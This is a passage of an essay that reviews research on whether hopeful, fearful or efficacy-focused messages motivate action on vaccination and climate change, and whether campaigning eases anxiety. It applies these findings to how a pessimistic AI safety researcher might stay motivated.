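This fits the idea that Lena needs to believe her work is useful more than she needs optimism or confidence in herself. However, messages that described the recommended action as *ineffective* did no worse than messages that didn't mention its effectiveness. If belief in the action were essential, calling it ineffective should have done some harm. Perhaps people already had opinions about vaccines and ignored the criticism. This analysis also shares many of its studies with the one from 2015, so it isn't fully independent support.

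Intentions are also much easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

### Hopeful and gloomy messages about climate change

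Climate researchers have tested hope more directly. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding compared an optimistic message about progress in limiting carbon emissions with a pessimistic one about the lack of it. The optimistic message left people less motivated to help, apparently because it reduced their distress and made the risk seem smaller. It gave them some reason to think others were dealing with the problem, much as Jensen would have predicted.

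Other kinds of hope look more useful. In 2019 Jennifer Marlon and colleagues reported on surveys that asked Americans what made them hopeful or doubtful about climate change. People with "constructive" hope, who thought for example that others were starting to act, tended to be more supportive of climate policies and more willing to take political action. People with "false" hope, who thought that God or nature would take care of the problem, tended to be less so on both counts. People who doubted that humanity was doing enough were also more engaged, while those who thought nothing could be done were less engaged.

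The engaged groups all believed that the outcome depends on what people do, though some were hopeful and others were worried. These were surveys, so the causation could run the other way. Someone who goes to meetings every week sees many other people taking action and may become hopeful as a result.

The largest experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), involved 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group, which read a passage of literature. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also do up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching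 for certain combinations of digits. Each page they finished paid for a real tree.

The gloomy message raised sharing by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also seemed to reduce support for policies among people who were initially unsure or sceptical about climate change.

The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience with the online survey, rather than because the exercises were gloomy. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but several other exercises now seemed to increase planting. Writing a letter to a child of the next generation, which wasn't a gloomy exercise, also reduced tree planting, though it raised support for policies by 2.6%, more than any other exercise did.

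In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict these results for the American participants. Neither group accurately predicted the effects on behaviour, so people who are certain that hope motivates, or that fear does, should probably be less certain.

A newer trial complicates the case for efficacy. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or a control group. They asked how much people intended to do about climate change, and how much good each action would do if many people took it. Some of the exercises had quite different effects on the two answers:

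| Exercise | Intention to act | Belief that the action has an impact |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining oneself in a bad future that people could have prevented | Rose more than in any other exercise | No clear change |
| Writing a letter to a child of the next generation | Rose nearly as much | Rose |
| Learning how much each action cuts emissions | No clear change | Rose |
| Learning about one's carbon footprint | No clear change | Rose |

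Imagining a good future brought about by climate action did not clearly raise intentions. The bad future made people angrier and more afraid. The letter made them angrier too, but it also made them more hopeful and determined.

Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing people's beliefs about impact may be neither necessary nor sufficient for motivating them. That counts against any simple claim that people act once they learn that an action works. But their question asked what would happen if many people acted. It didn't measure whether people thought their *own* contribution mattered, which is the belief Lena needs. Somebody can be sure that a million vegetarians would help the climate while doubting that her own diet would. The exercise also described a bad future that people could have prevented, so it wasn't a message of despair. And the trial measured only intentions, which take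 no effort to state.

None of these experiments shows that people must feel hopeful before they will act. In several, alarm motivated people at least as well as hope did, judging by what they said or intended to do. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* similarly found that people who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme measures against global risks. The experiments provide little evidence about despair, because hardly any of them told people that nothing they did could help.

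### Action as a remedy for anxiety

Campaigners often say that action is the best cure for anxiety, and some say it is the best source of hope. "Once we start to act, hope is everywhere," Thunberg said in a 2018 talk. If she is right, the argument that people need hope before they can act has the order backwards, and people who wait to feel hopeful before they begin may wait a long time.

A PauseAI volunteer's account partly supports this. Over about a year from March 2023, the volunteer became more and more anxious about extinction. They were already giving money and volunteering online, so these evidently weren't enough to prevent the anxiety. One evening they broke down in the shower, and then decided to do whatever seemed most useful, even if they hated the idea. They started a local group alone and began by handing out leaflets. They expected humiliation, but almost everyone was nice.

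The volunteer is still anxious when they act, and depressed when they don't. But they are now anxious about talking to strangers and preparing presentations rather than the end of the world. Action seems to have changed what they are anxious about, though they still think it more likely than not that everyone will die soon. They also say they have done a lot of emotional processing in the meantime, which may explain part of the change.

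In a 2022 study of 284 American students by Sarah Schwartz and colleagues, those who were more anxious about climate change tended to have more symptoms of depression. The link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with others. It did not seem to be weaker among those who took individual action, such as recycling.

This doesn't prove that campaigning protects anyone. Depressed students may lack the energy to go to meetings, so those who attend would be less depressed even if the meetings had no effect. Students with many friends may also be both happier and more likely to be invited. The bias could also run the opposite way. If anxiety drives people to campaign, activists will be more anxious than their neighbours even if campaigning calms them.

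A lottery could help test whether joining a campaign makes anxious people calmer. Suppose 200 anxious people apply to a campaign that has room to train only 100. The organisers draw lots, and everyone reports on their mood and sleep six months later. If the people who got in were calmer, joining would have caused the difference. The action itself still might not be what helped, since a campaign also provides company, a timetable and people who take the worry seriously. To find out, the organisers could invite some of those who weren't chosen to a weekly dinner with people who share their worry, but give them no campaign work.

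Which ingredient helps Ruth sleep matters when she chooses what to do, even if she doesn't care which it is. If she works for the relief, she will tend to prefer soothing tasks, which may not be the ones that reduce the risk. Posting a furious message online brings relief within minutes, while helping to draft a dull regulation may bring none for two years. The relief also gives her a reason to overrate whatever she is doing, because it would fade if she found out her work was useless. She could test herself by asking whether she would switch to a more useful project that left her feeling worse.

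Inaction isn't always a failure. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* tells readers that they may not be able to contribute yet, and that it's all right to spend time getting into a better position. Someone who has learned that only action relieves her anxiety might find that advice very hard to take, and do something rash instead.

### From a short message to years of work

All the experiments above concern health or the climate, and most measured people's reactions within minutes. The closest equivalent for AI, the survey of Soares's audience at Harvard, covered a single evening. None of this is strong evidence about Lena, who has to decide whether to spend another ten years on a problem she doesn't expect to solve.

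Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages in experiments worked better for things people have to do only once, such as getting a vaccine, than for things they have to keep doing. A research career takes years of continued work, so fear might get Lena to apply for the job but not help her keep doing it after a year or two.

Unlike people in online surveys, specialists also have salaries, colleagues and deadlines tied to the work, and usually some interest in the subject for its own sake. On an ordinary workday, Lena may think mostly about a bug in her code. Plenty of people work carefully without any view about whether their employer will succeed, and someone who finds the mathematics of AI fascinating could do useful safety research while feeling neither hope nor fear. People who think success is very unlikely may benefit from looking for a job that interests them in this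 way.

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, is a long-running example of work under extreme pessimism. It kept working after the 2022 post. In its 2024 communications strategy, it reported that it had moved its main effort from technical alignment research to policy, communications and technical governance. It now wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It didn't expect this to be easy, but called it "the most viable path".

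So its leaders could think catastrophe very likely and still change plans when they thought another plan had better odds. We would expect this of people who cared about the difference they could make and didn't need to believe they would win. But this is one organisation, and anyone who couldn't bear to work on those terms has presumably left. The people who stayed can show that not everyone needs hope in the sense of optimism, but we can't learn from them how many good researchers gave up because they had none.

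Lena may be one of the people who need hope. If she works badly with an estimate of 5% and would work well with one of 50%, that reflects her motivation and isn't evidence about AI. A researcher who raised her estimate to stay motivated would then use a false figure to choose which problems to work on. Lena could instead look for a part of the problem where progress shows within months, find more cheerful colleagues, or adopt Ladish's way of talking. If none of that helps, she could move to other work for a while without feeling guilty.
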